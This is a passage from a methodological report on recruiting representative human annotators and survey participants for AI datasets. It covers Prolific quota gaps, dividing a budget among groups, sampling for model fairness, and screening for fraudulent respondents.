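The same arithmetic applies to a team that designs its own quotas. If it splits the oldest bracket into 55–64, 65–74 and 75 or over, it has seven age brackets, and adding a Hispanic category gives it six ethnic groups. With two sexes, that makes 84 cells, and three levels of education raise the total to 252. If the team guaranteed each cell one place, a sample of 300 would have 48 places left to distribute in proportion to the population, and hardly any cell would have enough people to describe on its own.

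Prolific advises against splitting a large sample into several studies to get around the maximum sample size, because the combined sample is likely to be less representative. The first study would presumably use up the hard-to-find participants, leaving too few for the later ones.

### What filled quotas leave unmatched

Two studies compared Prolific's representative samples with other surveys that asked the same questions, and both found differences that the quotas had not removed.

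In *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026) used the AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which asks Americans what they think of AI systems and whether such systems deserve moral concern. In November and December 2024, they surveyed 1,510 people in a Prolific representative sample and 1,099 people recruited through the polling company Ipsos and other panels. The Ipsos quotas covered region, education and income as well as age, sex and ethnicity.

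Answers from the Ipsos and Prolific samples differed significantly on 82% of the items, even after weighting. With samples of this size, a gap of about four percentage points is statistically significant, so the 82% figure doesn't measure how large the differences were. Some gaps were larger. For example, 66% of the Ipsos sample supported a ban on developing sentient AI, compared with 57% of the Prolific sample. The Prolific participants also expressed less moral concern for AI and saw less risk in it.

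The Prolific quotas had worked reasonably well, with 36.5% of participants aged 55 or over (38.0% in the census) and 14% Black (12.0%). The mismatches lay elsewhere:

| Characteristic | Ipsos | Prolific |
|---|---|---|
| Hispanic (19.0% in the census) | 17.7% | 8% |
| Did not finish high school | 10.4% | 0.7% |
| Bachelor's degree or higher | 38.7% | 51.4% |
| No religion, agnostic or atheist | 22% | 36% |
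| Had talked with a robot or AI | 29% | 64% |

Adding these characteristics to the quotas would have done little to close the gaps between the samples, and the same goes for weighting. Pauketat and colleagues split each gap into a part that measured traits could explain and a remainder. On moral concern for AI, the Prolific average was 0.43 points lower, and differences in age, sex, income, politics and experience with AI explained only 4.3% of that, or about 0.02 points. For several other measures, the Prolific sample's traits predicted a gap in the opposite direction from the one observed.

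The study doesn't show which sample was closer to the truth. The Ipsos panels, like Prolific, consist of people who volunteered to take surveys. The Ipsos sample has the advantage of matching the census on more characteristics, but 17% of its members believed that sentient AIs already exist, compared with 11% on Prolific, and some of those answers may have been careless. AI is probably also an unusually bad topic for Prolific, where many participants work on AI studies.

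Tang, Birrell and Lerner (2022), in *Replication*, used a better benchmark, a 2019 Pew survey of 4,272 people from a randomly recruited panel. They put 30 of its questions about online privacy and security to 800 people on MTurk, 800 in a Prolific representative sample and 800 in a Prolific sample balanced only by gender. They measured the distance between two samples' answers to a question as half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares giving each answer. On a question about what website cookies do, 62.6% of Pew's respondents were right, 9.3% were wrong and 28.2% weren't sure. In the representative sample, the shares were 89.7%, 3.8% and 6.5%. The distance is (27.1 + 5.5 + 21.7) / 2 = 27 points, so roughly a quarter of the answers in one sample would have to change for the two to match.

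The average distance over all 30 questions was 29 points for MTurk, 14 for the gender-balanced sample and 13 for the representative one, so the extra quotas on Prolific reduced the distance by one point. The representative sample took 49 hours to fill and cost $2,784, while the gender-balanced one took 2.5 hours and cost $1,600. Prolific stopped charging extra for representative samples in 2024 (Denison, 2024, *What's new*), but they probably still take longer to fill.

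How closely the samples matched Pew depended more on the type of question than on the quotas. The representative sample was within 5 to 7 points of Pew on people's experiences, perceptions and beliefs, but 22 points away on social media use and 23 on factual knowledge, where Prolific participants did much better than the public. Some of the knowledge gap could reflect the time between the surveys. For AI data, this suggests that Prolific ratings of whether a company's conduct is acceptable are more trustworthy than ratings of whether an explanation of encryption is easy to follow.

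Tang and colleagues also compared subgroups with the same subgroups in Pew's survey. Black and Asian participants were only 1 to 2 points further from their counterparts than the whole sample was from the public. That difference may be noise, because the sample had only about 104 Black participants and distances tend to be larger in small groups by chance. Distances varied more by age and education. On the knowledge questions, participants under 30 were 15 points from their counterparts, and those aged 50 or over were 28 points away. Participants who had not gone beyond high school were 27 points away, and college graduates were 13 points away.

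On this topic, Black participants recruited through a quota answered much as Black Americans in general do, but older participants recruited through a quota were noticeably more knowledgeable than their age group. The study examined one characteristic at a time, so it has no result for older Black participants.

### When a cell will not fill

Waiting is the least expensive way to fill a quota, provided that enough eligible people are active. Tang and colleagues ran two extra surveys, each restricted to a small group, and left them open for eight days. They recruited 79 of the 294 Indigenous participants (27%) and 197 of the 1,231 transgender participants (16%) whom Prolific listed as active in the previous 90 days. The surveys took six minutes and paid $1.50. At those rates, a team that wants 150 people from one cell in eight days needs roughly 560 to 940 active people who qualify. If the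 Audience Checker shows 200, another week is unlikely to be enough.

Higher pay may speed up recruitment, as it did for older MTurk workers, but it leaves less money for every other cell. It also can't recruit people who never joined the platform. In *Thriving from Work Questionnaire*, Voss, Halvorsen and colleagues (2025) wanted 375 people in each of three age groups to test a survey about well-being at work. Prolific had 104,637 registered US residents, and the team found 375 workers aged 20 to 49 and 352 aged 50 to 59, but only 265 aged 60 or over. The oldest group was 6.4% Hispanic, against a target of 19%, and 1.9% Asian, against 6.6%. Black workers were not among the underrepresented groups.

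A team can also merge cells. Pew Research Center's *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?* combined the two youngest age groups, the two lowest education levels, and all races other than white when weighting, to avoid combinations with few or no people. That is reasonable for adjusting a national average, but in recruitment a single "not white" cell would let older Asian participants fill places meant for older Black ones. Merging men and women within the older Black group would usually do less damage, unless there is reason to expect them to differ on the task. Voss and colleagues did something close to merging when they recruited extra multiracial participants to increase the number from under-represented groups. This raised the total but could not show what the missing Hispanic and Asian workers thought.

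Throwing away surplus participants to restore the proportions works badly. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) contains 1,500 people's conversations with a range of chatbots and their scores for the replies. It includes representative samples from the UK and the US in which Prolific had reallocated some places. The US sample had no Asian women aged 45 to 54 and too many white, middle-aged people. Selecting people to match the census by age, sex and ethnicity together cut the eligible UK participants from 283 to 243 and the US participants from 297 to 230. Some groups still differed from the census by as much as 7 percentage points, and the UK sample was still short of people aged 65 or over. The researchers note that a smaller sample represents people worse on everything they didn't measure. They released the full data and marked which participants belonged to the balanced subset, so later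 users can choose either.

If the team drops the group, it should narrow its claim to match, for example from "US adults" to "US adults under 55". This is more honest than giving its places to other groups and still calling the sample "representative", although both leave out the same people.

Whatever the team does, it should report the gap between its quotas and the people it recruited. Voss and colleagues published the share they wanted and the share they got for each group that fell short, and *Human Trust in AI Search* printed its age distribution beside the census. Both are more useful than an accuracy score, but neither breaks the figures down by cell. A better table would have a row for each cell, showing its quota, the number of places filled before the rules changed, and the final number filled by people who belonged in that cell. A reader who saw "13, 0, 0" in the row for older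 Black participants would know not to use the dataset to describe them.

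## Dividing a fixed budget among groups

Two groups with the same quota can take different shares of the budget, because some groups cost more per person than others. The labelling company that recruited for *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), a study of chatbot preferences in five countries, set hourly rates from $28 to $90 depending on country and education. On a crowdsourcing platform, the extra cost may come from higher rewards for scarce groups or from the work of finding them elsewhere. The right number of people from each group depends on what one more person would cost and how much that person would add to the dataset.

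### What 20 people can show

If a team repeated a survey many times with new people, the average answer would shift a little each time. The standard error is the typical size of that shift:

standard error = S / √n

Here *S* is the spread (standard deviation) of individual answers and *n* is the number of people. The margins of error given earlier are 1.96 standard errors. Because of the square root, a team has to recruit four times as many people to halve the standard error.

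If ratings run from 1 to 5 with a standard deviation of 1, a sample of 20 people has a standard error of 0.22 and a margin of error of about 0.44. A group whose sample averages 3.0 might therefore have a true average of 2.6 or 3.4. One careless person who clicks 5 instead of 1 moves the sample average by 0.2.

Comparisons between groups are even less reliable. Suppose older annotators really rate a comment 0.4 points higher than younger ones, as in the earlier example. A team with 20 people in each group would get a statistically significant result only about a quarter of the time. The observed gap would have to exceed 0.6 to be significant, so any team that found a significant gap would overstate the real one by at least half.

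Some researchers set a minimum number of answers per group. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026), which trains chatbots on the survey answers of demographic groups, uses a question for a group only if more than 30 members of that group answered it, so that the group's most common answer rests on a usable sample. Thirty is still a low minimum. If 60% of a group prefers one of two answers, a sample of 30 will show the other answer ahead about one time in ten.

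More data from the same few people helps only a little, as noted earlier for speech recordings. Herron and colleagues point to speech studies that claimed significant differences from small numbers of speakers, probably because the researchers counted recordings or hours of speech rather than speakers. They recommend averaging each speaker's error before comparing speakers. Otherwise, one talkative person with an unusual voice can determine the result for a whole group.

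A fixed budget for ratings also has to be split between the number of items and the number of people who rate each one. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 for the DICES safety ratings and from 9 to 20 for a set of toxicity ratings once the analysis took account of each person's rating habits across items.

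*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* tests how sample size affects the choice of a chatbot. The researchers drew random samples of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people, let each sample choose the chatbot it rated highest, and checked how much the whole group liked the choice. The smaller the sample, the more often it chose a chatbot that people in general liked less.

### Three ways to spend $10,000

Suppose group A is 87% of the population and costs $5 a person, while group B is 13% and costs $20. Answers have a spread of 1 in both groups.

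The team could try to estimate the population average as precisely as possible. The standard rule for this appears in *Optimal Dynamic Sample Allocation Among Strata* and in the manual for a widely used statistics program, SAS's *The SURVEYSELECT Procedure*:

n ∝ W × S / √c

*W* is the group's share of the population, *S* its spread and *c* its cost per person. The squared standard error of the population average is the sum of W²S²/n over the groups. One more dollar pays for 1/c more people in a group and reduces its term by about W²S²/(c × n²). If the reduction is larger for group A than for group B, moving money from B to A lowers the total. The total is therefore smallest when the reductions are equal. Solving for n gives the square root, with n proportional to W × S / √c.

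In the example, this rule gives 1,540 people from A and 115 from B. A simpler rule is to match the population shares, which gives 1,252 from A and 187 from B. Another is to recruit equal numbers, which gives 400 from each group. All three samples cost $10,000.

| Rule | People from A | People from B | Standard error, A | Standard error, B | Standard error, population average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
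| Best for the average | 1,540 | 115 | 0.025 | 0.093 | 0.025 |
| Proportional shares | 1,252 | 187 | 0.028 | 0.073 | 0.026 |
| Equal numbers | 400 | 400 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.044 |

The best-average rule suits someone who wants a single national figure. Proportional shares raise that figure's standard error by only 4% and cut group B's by about a fifth, so they seem the better choice unless nobody will ever look at group B separately.

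Recruiting equal numbers from each group benefits group B, which gets $8,000 of the budget despite being 13% of the population. It also makes the estimate of the national average less precise, and the team would need about three times the budget to recover that precision.

When costs differ this much, wanting to compare the groups is a weak reason for recruiting equal numbers, though researchers often give it. The standard error of the difference between two averages is √(S²/n_A + S²/n_B), or 0.071 with 400 people from each group. If the team splits the money equally instead, it gets 1,000 people from A and 250 from B. The standard error of the difference is still 0.071, and that of the population average falls from 0.044 to 0.029. The most precise comparison for $10,000 uses 667 people from A and 333 from B, which lowers the standard error of the difference only slightly, to 0.067. The balanced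 sample described earlier was the right design for comparing groups because every place cost the same.

The best split also depends on how much answers vary within each group, which a team rarely knows in advance. If B's answers varied twice as much as A's, the best-average rule would take 1,252 from A and 187 from B. These are the proportional shares, because the doubled spread cancels the square root of the fourfold cost. *Stratification*, a textbook chapter on survey sampling, warns that the best split for one variable may be far from the best for another. A team that collects both voice recordings and offensiveness ratings from the same people can't choose a split that is best for both, so a simple rule that is roughly right for each is probably safer.

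Precision for the whole population can also hide a loss for a minority. In the PRISM test, samples of 100 white Americans chose chatbots that suited the US population at least as well as those chosen by representative samples of 100, but participants who weren't white were worse off.

### What a weighted sample is worth

A team that chose 400 and 400 can still estimate the national average by weighting. Each person from A counts as 0.87 / 0.5 = 1.74 people and each person from B as 0.13 / 0.5 = 0.26. The effective sample size shows how much precision this costs. It is the number of equally weighted people who would give the same precision:

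effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

The weights add up to 800 and their squares to about 1,238, so the sample has an effective size of 800² / 1,238, or about 517 people. The same formula gives about 361 for the balanced sample of 600 described at the start of this report. These figures apply only to the population average, and the effective size for B's own average is still the full 400 people from B.

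Weighting a scarce group up reduces precision far more than weighting a plentiful one down. If a sample of 1,000 includes only five people from B, each counts as 26 people, and the whole sample is about as precise as an unweighted sample of 242. The formula measures only precision, not whether the five are unusual members of their group. Earlier comparisons of Prolific samples with other surveys found large gaps that weighting did not remove.

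Sometimes a team can choose where to recruit but not which group each person comes from. *Learning from Biased and Costly Data Sources* (Harding, Singh and Kandasamy, 2026) gives an example in which researchers have $1,000 to estimate average body mass index in a state where 25% of adults are physically active. An urban clinic charges $1 a person, but 80% of its patients are active. A rural clinic charges $2 a person, and its share of active patients matches the state's. The researchers learn whether a patient is active only after taking the measurement.

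Spending the whole budget at the cheaper urban clinic recruits 1,000 people, but their lopsided mix reduces the effective sample to about 346 after weighting. The rural clinic is clearly the better choice if only one is used, because the same money recruits 500 people who need no weights. The best plan recruits 152 people from the urban clinic and 424 from the rural one, for an effective sample of about 529. That is only 6% more than the rural clinic alone provides, so a team with one well-matched source may not need to split its budget.

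Harding and colleagues assume that every group appears in at least one source, and that people in the same group would answer alike whichever source they came from. The second assumption often fails for older people, because those on crowdsourcing platforms tend to be healthier and better educated than others their age. Adding a second source may then change the estimate as well as its precision.

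Without that second assumption, weighting fails. If nobody from B takes part, B's weight is 0.13 divided by zero. A team can drop B and scale A up to 100%, but that assumes B would have answered exactly as A did. Suppose A averages 3.0 and B would have averaged 3.4. The true population average is 3.05, but the team reports 3.0 however many people it recruits from A. Spending the whole $10,000 on 2,000 people from A would reduce the standard error to 0.022, so the confidence interval would probably exclude the true average.

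The team can at least work out how wrong it might be. On a scale from 1 to 5, B's average must lie between 1 and 5, so the population average must lie between 2.74 and 3.26. This range is valid but wide, and B's own average could still be anywhere on the scale. Recruiting even 20 people from B would narrow the range a great deal.

### How a model's errors fall as a group's data grows

The rules above suit datasets built to measure something. When a team uses a dataset to train a model, it cares about how well the model works for each group, and examples from one group may improve the model's performance for another.

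Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, describe a group's error with three terms:

error for group g ≈ σ² / n_g^p + τ² / n^q + δ

Here *n_g* is the number of training examples from the group and *n* is the total from all groups. The first term, scaled by σ², shrinks only with more data from the group itself, while the second shrinks with more data from any group. The exponents *p* and *q* set how quickly these two terms shrink. The last term, δ, is error that more data won't remove.

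If *p* is the same for every group, the split that minimises the model's average error over the population gives each group a share proportional to

(population share × σ²)^(1/(p+1))

When σ is also equal across groups and *p* is 1, each group's share of the training data should be proportional to the square root of its population share. Group B, at 13% of the population, should then supply 28% of the data, even for a developer who cares only about average error. The rule for estimating an average gives B 13% when costs are equal. The two rules differ because B's error has a weight of 13% in the model's average error, while B's uncertainty has a weight of 13% squared, or less than 2%, in the squared standard error of a national average.

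Including the $5 and $20 costs in the same calculation gives 1,128 people from A and 218 from B, nearly twice the table's 115 for B. A team that uses the survey rule to build a training set may therefore recruit too few people from the smaller group.

But the figure depends heavily on *p*. Rolf and colleagues fitted the formula to five datasets and got values of *p* between about 0.02 and 0.54. With *p* at 0.2, B's best share at equal cost is 17%, not far above its population share. Their exponents also differed between groups, while the rule assumes they are the same.

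One of the five datasets contains photographs of skin lesions, which a model classified as benign or malignant. The researchers divided the patients into those aged 55 or over and those under 55. With the total fixed at 4,092 images, overall error rose sharply when images of older patients made up less than 20% of the dataset. The fitted curves suggested that older patients' error depended on their own images, while younger patients benefited from images of both groups. The fitted value of *p* for older patients was 0.2, so doubling their images would cut their error by about 13%. Rolf and colleagues warn against reading the fitted numbers too exactly, and the estimate of how much younger patients' images helped older ones was extremely uncertain.

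More data can even make a model worse. The full skin collection had 16,965 training images, of which 7,401 came from a single study that contained only benign lesions. A model trained without that study did slightly better on images from outside it (0.905 instead of 0.890 on a measure of ranking accuracy where 1 is perfect).

Reweighting the examples during training helped most when one group had very few, but it helped less than a better mix of data did. On a set of book reviews, reweighting made the model worse.

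### Choosing the split by what the model needs

Cai, Encarnacion and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Sampling Strategies to Construct Equitable Training Datasets*, add prices and priorities. They call the function that connects the training data to the model's expected performance for a group that group's learning curve, *M*. A team with budget *B* chooses the numbers n₁, n₂ and so on to

maximise a₁M₁ + a₂M₂ + … while keeping c₁n₁ + c₂n₂ + … ≤ B

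Each *c* is a group's cost per example, and each *a* is how much the team values good performance for that group. Stating these values openly lets anyone who disagrees with them substitute their own and calculate how far the dataset falls short of the one they would have wanted.

Cai and colleagues also considered subtracting a penalty for unequal performance. With a large enough penalty, scores of 1, 1 and 1 for three groups would rank above scores of 2, 3 and 4, even though every group does better in the second case. Taking the logarithm of each group's performance avoids this, because it favours the worst-served groups but still rewards any improvement.

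The first example is a model that detects deforestation in satellite images of four countries. The budget is 1,000, and an image costs 2 in Country 3 and 1 in the other countries. Images from one country help the model in the others at 30% of their full value. Country 2's images are worth half as much for Country 2 as the other countries' images are for their own countries. Performance is the square root of the resulting total value.

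| Strategy | Country 1 | Country 2 | Country 3 | Country 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers | 19.5 | 16.7 | 19.5 | 19.5 | 18.8 |
| In proportion to land area | 19.7 | 16.7 | 19.7 | 17.6 | 18.4 |
| Equal performance | 18.8 | 18.8 | 18.8 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Best average | 25.5 | 17.3 | 17.3 | 25.5 | 21.4 |

Buying 500 images each from Countries 1 and 4 and none from the other two gives the best average. Country 2 still does slightly better than with equal numbers, because the team buys more images in total, but Country 3 does worse. If the team values Country 4 at 1.5 times the others, the best plan is 143 images from Country 1 and 857 from Country 4.

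This result depends on the assumption that other countries' images are worth 30%, so it doesn't by itself justify skipping expensive groups. If those images were worth nothing, the best choice under the same objective would be to buy from all four countries, roughly 333, 167, 83 and 333 images. A team that wants to leave out a costly group therefore needs evidence that other people's data helps that group, which requires testing the model on some of the group's members.

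Teams seldom know the learning curves beforehand. Cai and colleagues therefore propose an adaptive algorithm:

1. Start with a small sample from every group and train the model.
2. Estimate how much the objective would rise if the next fixed sum went to each group in turn.
3. Spend that sum on the group with the largest estimated gain.
4. Retrain, update the estimates and repeat until the money runs out.

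They proved that this finds the best split when each group's curve rises more and more slowly and no group's data changes the value of another's. In simulations with two to ten groups and random costs, it also came close to the best split when one group's data made another's more valuable, as long as each step was small.

They then tested it on simulated genomes of 200,000 people of European descent and 200,000 of African descent. The task was to predict who would develop a disease that affects 5% of each population. Treating someone cost 5 and was worth 100 if that person would otherwise have become ill, and doctors treated anyone whose predicted risk was above 5%. A perfect predictor would be worth 4.75 per person. The team could buy 5,000 pairs of genomes, each pairing one person with the disease and one without, and began with 500 pairs from each population.

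As the training data grew from 500 to 5,000 pairs, the model's value rose from 1.69 to 2.31 per person for the African group and from 0.158 to 0.447 for the European group. A strategy that always bought data for the worse-served group spent everything on the European group, gained very little there, and gave up much larger gains for the African group. A strategy that matched the US population also bought mostly European genomes and had a similar but milder effect. The adaptive algorithm came close to the best possible result over a wide range of priorities.

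In practice, such predictors usually work worse for people of African descent, but Cai and colleagues chose the simulated genes so that the predictor would work better for this group. They say that the result doesn't represent broader trends. Sampling cost the same for both populations, so the experiment didn't test how the algorithm handles unequal costs. Each population also had its own model, which is the case the proof covers. The experiment shows that the algorithm can find a good split from noisy estimates, but not that it would work for a chatbot.

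A small pilot can also mislead. Rolf and colleagues used a pilot of 2,500 reviews each of history and fantasy books to choose the split for a larger set. On average, their choice gave a lower worst-group error than equal or proportional splits, without raising overall error. But when the new set was eight times the size of the pilot, the recommended share for one group ranged from almost nothing to 82%, depending on which reviews were in the pilot. Buying data in several rounds is safer than making one large purchase based on one pilot.

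### When a group's share makes no difference

All of this assumes that a group's own data matters. Alloula, Jones and colleagues tested that assumption in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025). They fine-tuned existing models (trained them further) on chest X-rays, skin images and online comments, changing one group's share of the data from 0% to 100% while keeping the total fixed. The chest X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether or not its training data included any. A skin-image model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if its training data included none from there.

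Differences in how the existing model represented groups internally were a better guide to whom to recruit than the signs many teams use, which are a group's rarity in the original training data and the model's poor performance on it. Those signs helped little. If the model already represented two groups' images similarly, more data from one of them added little. In two large radiology models, balancing the data by sex or race had little effect, while balancing by type of scan raised average accuracy by about 3 percentage points.

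The two age results are compatible, since Rolf and colleagues studied skin images and Alloula and colleagues found no age effect in chest X-rays. It makes sense for dataset builders to measure whether a characteristic matters before paying to recruit by it. Alloula and colleagues tested only yes-or-no classification and broad groups, and they caution that finding no effect for "white" and "non-white" patients doesn't rule out differences between narrower ethnic groups.

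### Ratings and chatbots

*Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić, 2026) applied an adaptive rule to the POPQUORN ratings from Prolific. A language model rated every text, and the rule directed a small budget for human ratings to the groups where the model seemed least accurate. For both politeness and offensiveness, those were annotators aged 50 or over.

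For offensiveness, the adaptive rule took an average of 25.8 ratings from the oldest group instead of 21.6, and its error fell from 5.64 to 5.24 percentage points. The average error over all three age groups rose from 3.86 to 6.04, so error for the two younger groups roughly doubled. Politeness showed the same pattern, with a larger improvement for the oldest group. Moving about four ratings can hardly have caused that much error by itself. The uneven weights the method needs are a more likely cause, though chance is possible with 20 trials. On this evidence, Mehrotra and colleagues' method suits a team that cares mainly about its worst-served group, and other teams might as well sample at random.

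For chatbots, the evidence is mostly about whose feedback is used, and less about how much. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany on Prolific to rate chatbot answers. They then trained seven language models on equal-sized sets of ratings from contrasting groups. Models trained on white participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher on emotional awareness than those trained on Black participants' ratings, and models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. Another language model did the scoring, and its scores for emotional awareness may reflect one group's view of it more than the other's.

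How Ali and colleagues combined the ratings mattered more. Training on every rating cut toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.158 for the majority vote. Some of that difference could come from having more examples, but averaging the ratings, which leaves one label per answer, did almost as well (0.229). This fits the earlier point that reducing answers to a majority label can cancel the benefit of a careful mix of annotators. The study did not train models by age group, and it under-represented older people.

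Training methods can make up for some imbalance in the data. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) describes a method that learns what different groups' preferences have in common. When a minority supplied 1% of the data in a film-review task, this method scored 16.5% higher for that minority than an earlier method designed to protect the worst-off group. On mathematics problems, it did better than the earlier method in only three of five settings.

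*Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) offers a simpler remedy for a reward model trained across many users' devices. With unbalanced groups, the model's initial accuracy ranged from about 10% for one group to 98% for another, and a few more training steps barely helped. Including at least one user from each of the four groups in every training round restored the model's ability to adapt. This works only if the developer knows which group each user belongs to and has at least one user from every group.

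## Checking who took part and whether the answers are good

A quota is only useful if the people who fill it belong to the group. But reserving places for a group gives other people a reason to claim membership, and a few false claims do the most damage when the group is small. The Amazon study described earlier suggested that about one person in 140 on its platforms was Black and aged 55 or over. In a pool of 10,000, that is about 71 people. If 1% of the others lied to get into a well-paid study, the 99 impostors would outnumber the genuine members.

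Some surveys of narrow groups have drawn many fraudulent responses. *Fraudulent respondents and bots in nonprobability surveys* (2026), a review by NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, cites a survey of one subpopulation in which Bell and Gift found signs of false identity in over 81% of respondents. Some had taken the survey repeatedly under different identities. In a survey of US beekeepers, only 4% of 2,622 responses were legitimate.

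### What false claims do to the results

In December 2023, The Economist and YouGov reported a poll finding that one in five young Americans thought the Holocaust was a myth. That finding was almost certainly wrong, according to Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024). Keeter (2024), in *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results*, argues that online opt-in polls are especially unreliable for young people and Hispanic adults.

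The reason seems to be that many people in those groups are not who they say they are. Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* compared three opt-in samples with three panels recruited by random sampling, using government figures as the benchmark. Only 0.1% of US adults had received at least three of four government benefits (food stamps, Social Security, unemployment pay and workers' compensation) in the previous year. In the opt-in samples, 6% to 9% of people claimed to have done so, as did 15% to 18% of those who gave their age as 18 to 29. Pew attributes this to people who say yes to everything, perhaps because a "no" might screen them out of a paid survey.

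Hardly anyone who gave an age of 65 or over answered this way. The average error for that group was 2.6 percentage points, compared with 11.2 for the youngest. Respondents picked their year of birth from a menu with recent years at the top, and Pew suggests that impostors may not have bothered to scroll down. A team that reserves places for people over 55 gives impostors a reason to choose an earlier year, so its older group may not be as reliable.

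False claims about demographics can also create an apparent difference between groups where none exists. An earlier experiment on Lucid, a marketplace for survey respondents, randomly worded statements about the news positively or negatively, such as that the Pope had or had not endorsed Donald Trump. The gap between answers to the two versions measures how readily people agree with whatever they read. After a coding error was corrected, people who reported a postgraduate degree appeared to be the most prone to this, contrary to decades of research. Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein (2026), in *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, repeated the experiment in August 2025 with 2,193 people on Lucid (now owned by Cint) and 3,036 on Forthright, a panel with better quality control. The odd result appeared again on Lucid but not on Forthright, where people's overall tendency to agree was less than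 half as strong. The most likely explanation is that some Lucid respondents falsely claimed to have the degree and had no interest in the questions.

Careful impostors have the opposite effect and hide real differences between groups. Suppose Black and white annotators differ by 0.4 points on a rating scale, but 30% of the people in the Black quota are white. The measured gap shrinks to 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 points. The team would then need about twice as many people in each group, by the earlier formula for comparing two groups. Weighting the quota up doesn't help, because it also gives the impostors more weight.

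### Profiles, documents and repeated questions

The easiest defence is to avoid telling people who the study is for. Prescreening works well for this because participants answered the profile questions before the study existed. The study's title and description should not reveal the target group either. An impostor could still have guessed when signing up which groups researchers look for, and Pew suggests this as one reason bogus respondents claim to be young or Hispanic.

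Identity documents are a stronger check on some characteristics than on others. Prolific uses an outside company's tool to confirm that each participant is a unique, real person. The tool compares the document with the participant's date of birth but not with their race. For a cell such as "Black, 55 or over", this makes it hard for a 25-year-old to qualify but doesn't stop a white 60-year-old from claiming to be Black. Checking a document at sign-up also can't confirm who is using the account a year later.

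The team can also repeat the profile questions about race and year of birth inside the study. A mismatch in year of birth is more suspicious than one in race, because people may honestly give a different answer about their race, as in the Jakobsen study.

Repeated questions can also test carelessness. Kay (2025) gave people 27 pairs of contradictory statements, such as "I talk a lot" and "I rarely talk". Truthful answers to the two statements should be negatively correlated, while random clicking would produce a correlation of about zero. On MTurk, over 96% of the pairs were positively correlated, which can only happen if many people give similar answers to both statements. Most pairs were negatively correlated on Prolific and on CloudResearch's Connect, though Kay had only 100 people on each. Neither common attention checks nor admitting only workers with good records fixed the MTurk data.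 MTurk has closed, but datasets from its last years are still in use, and agreement between their annotators may partly reflect a shared habit of agreeing with everything.

### Pew's test of three screens

*No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) is the most detailed recent test of other defences. For this study, Pew surveyed 11,114 US adults in November 2024, whom CloudResearch supplied from the Lucid marketplace without demographic quotas. Because they came from opt-in survey panels, the rates of bad data don't carry over directly to Prolific or Connect, where participants pass more checks before they see a study.

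Mercer tried each method on the same people and removed nobody until afterwards. The four trap questions asked about things that were almost certainly untrue of everyone: using a made-up social network called Fizzypress (6% said yes), receiving payments from a railway agency that closed in 1920 (9%), visiting the International Space Station (10%) and serving on a Polar-class icebreaker (8%). Any yes counted as a failure, and 1,963 people (18%) failed. The best single question would have missed more than two-fifths of them, so it is worth asking several.

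The second method was Sentry, a prescreening system that CloudResearch sells. Before a survey starts, Sentry checks people's device and location, a written answer, and their responses to a few short questions designed to catch those who are careless or agree with everything. Nearly half of the sample, 5,369 people, failed at least one check. Of those who failed, 70% gave a poor written answer, the most common reason, and 7% showed signs of fraud.

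For the third method, Pew asked people for their name and home address and looked them up in a commercial database of nearly all registered US voters. Only 49% agreed to give these details, and Pew found 73% of those in the database. That left 3,977 people, or 36% of the sample.

Mercer then measured how good the remaining answers were. One measure was the share of people who said yes to at least 10 of 15 yes/no questions. Another was the share who wrote something irrelevant, nonsensical or apparently machine-written when asked what politicians should know about their situation. To measure the order effect, Pew reversed the answer options for half the sample on 13 questions. Careless people tend to pick whichever option comes first, so a larger difference between the two halves means more carelessness.

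| Screen | People removed | Yes to 10 or more | Bad written answers | Average order effect, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 7% | 12% | 7 |
| Trap questions | 18% | 1% | 7% | 3 |
| Prescreening | 48% | 2% | 5% | 4 |
| Voter file | 64% | 12% | About 12% | 9 |

Trap questions did about as well as prescreening while removing far fewer people. However, in normal use prescreening turns people away before they do any work, an advantage the table doesn't show.

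Matching people to the voter file made the data slightly worse. About four-fifths of the people it removed had declined to give their name and address, and they were mostly good respondents. Only 3% of those who declined said yes to 10 or more questions, compared with 12% of those who agreed to give details. People who take a survey seriously also seem to be more careful about their privacy. Some bogus respondents gave details, possibly somebody else's, that matched the file.

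Removing bad answers can also make an estimate less accurate. Before any screening, the survey had Donald Trump and Kamala Harris tied at 48% in the 2024 election, close to the real result, in which Trump got 50%. After prescreening, Harris led by 6 points. The genuine respondents leaned too far towards Harris, and the bogus ones had offset this because most of them said they had voted for Trump. In a Pew study about the 2020 election, most bogus respondents claimed to have voted for Biden, so they may name whoever won. A team therefore can't judge a filter by whether one total moves closer to a known figure.

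### What the figures imply for Black contributors

Trap questions flagged people who said they were Hispanic at a rate 22 percentage points higher than people who said they were white, and for prescreening the gap was 19 points. Both methods were also especially likely to flag people who said they were 18 to 29. Mercer reads this as a sign that insincere people claim to belong to these groups, and warns against concluding that young or Hispanic people are poor survey-takers. Results from panels recruited by random sampling support this reading. About 2% of Hispanic adults on those panels said yes to 10 or more questions, compared with 19% of people who claimed to be Hispanic in the opt-in samples. Mercer's data can't rule out that genuine young or Hispanic people who join opt-in panels are also more careless than others their age.

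The pattern for Black respondents is much milder. The table shows the average order effect by the group people said they belonged to.

| Group claimed | No screen | Trap questions | Prescreening | Voter file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 6 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Black | 8 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
| Hispanic | 12 | 5 | 6 | 16 |
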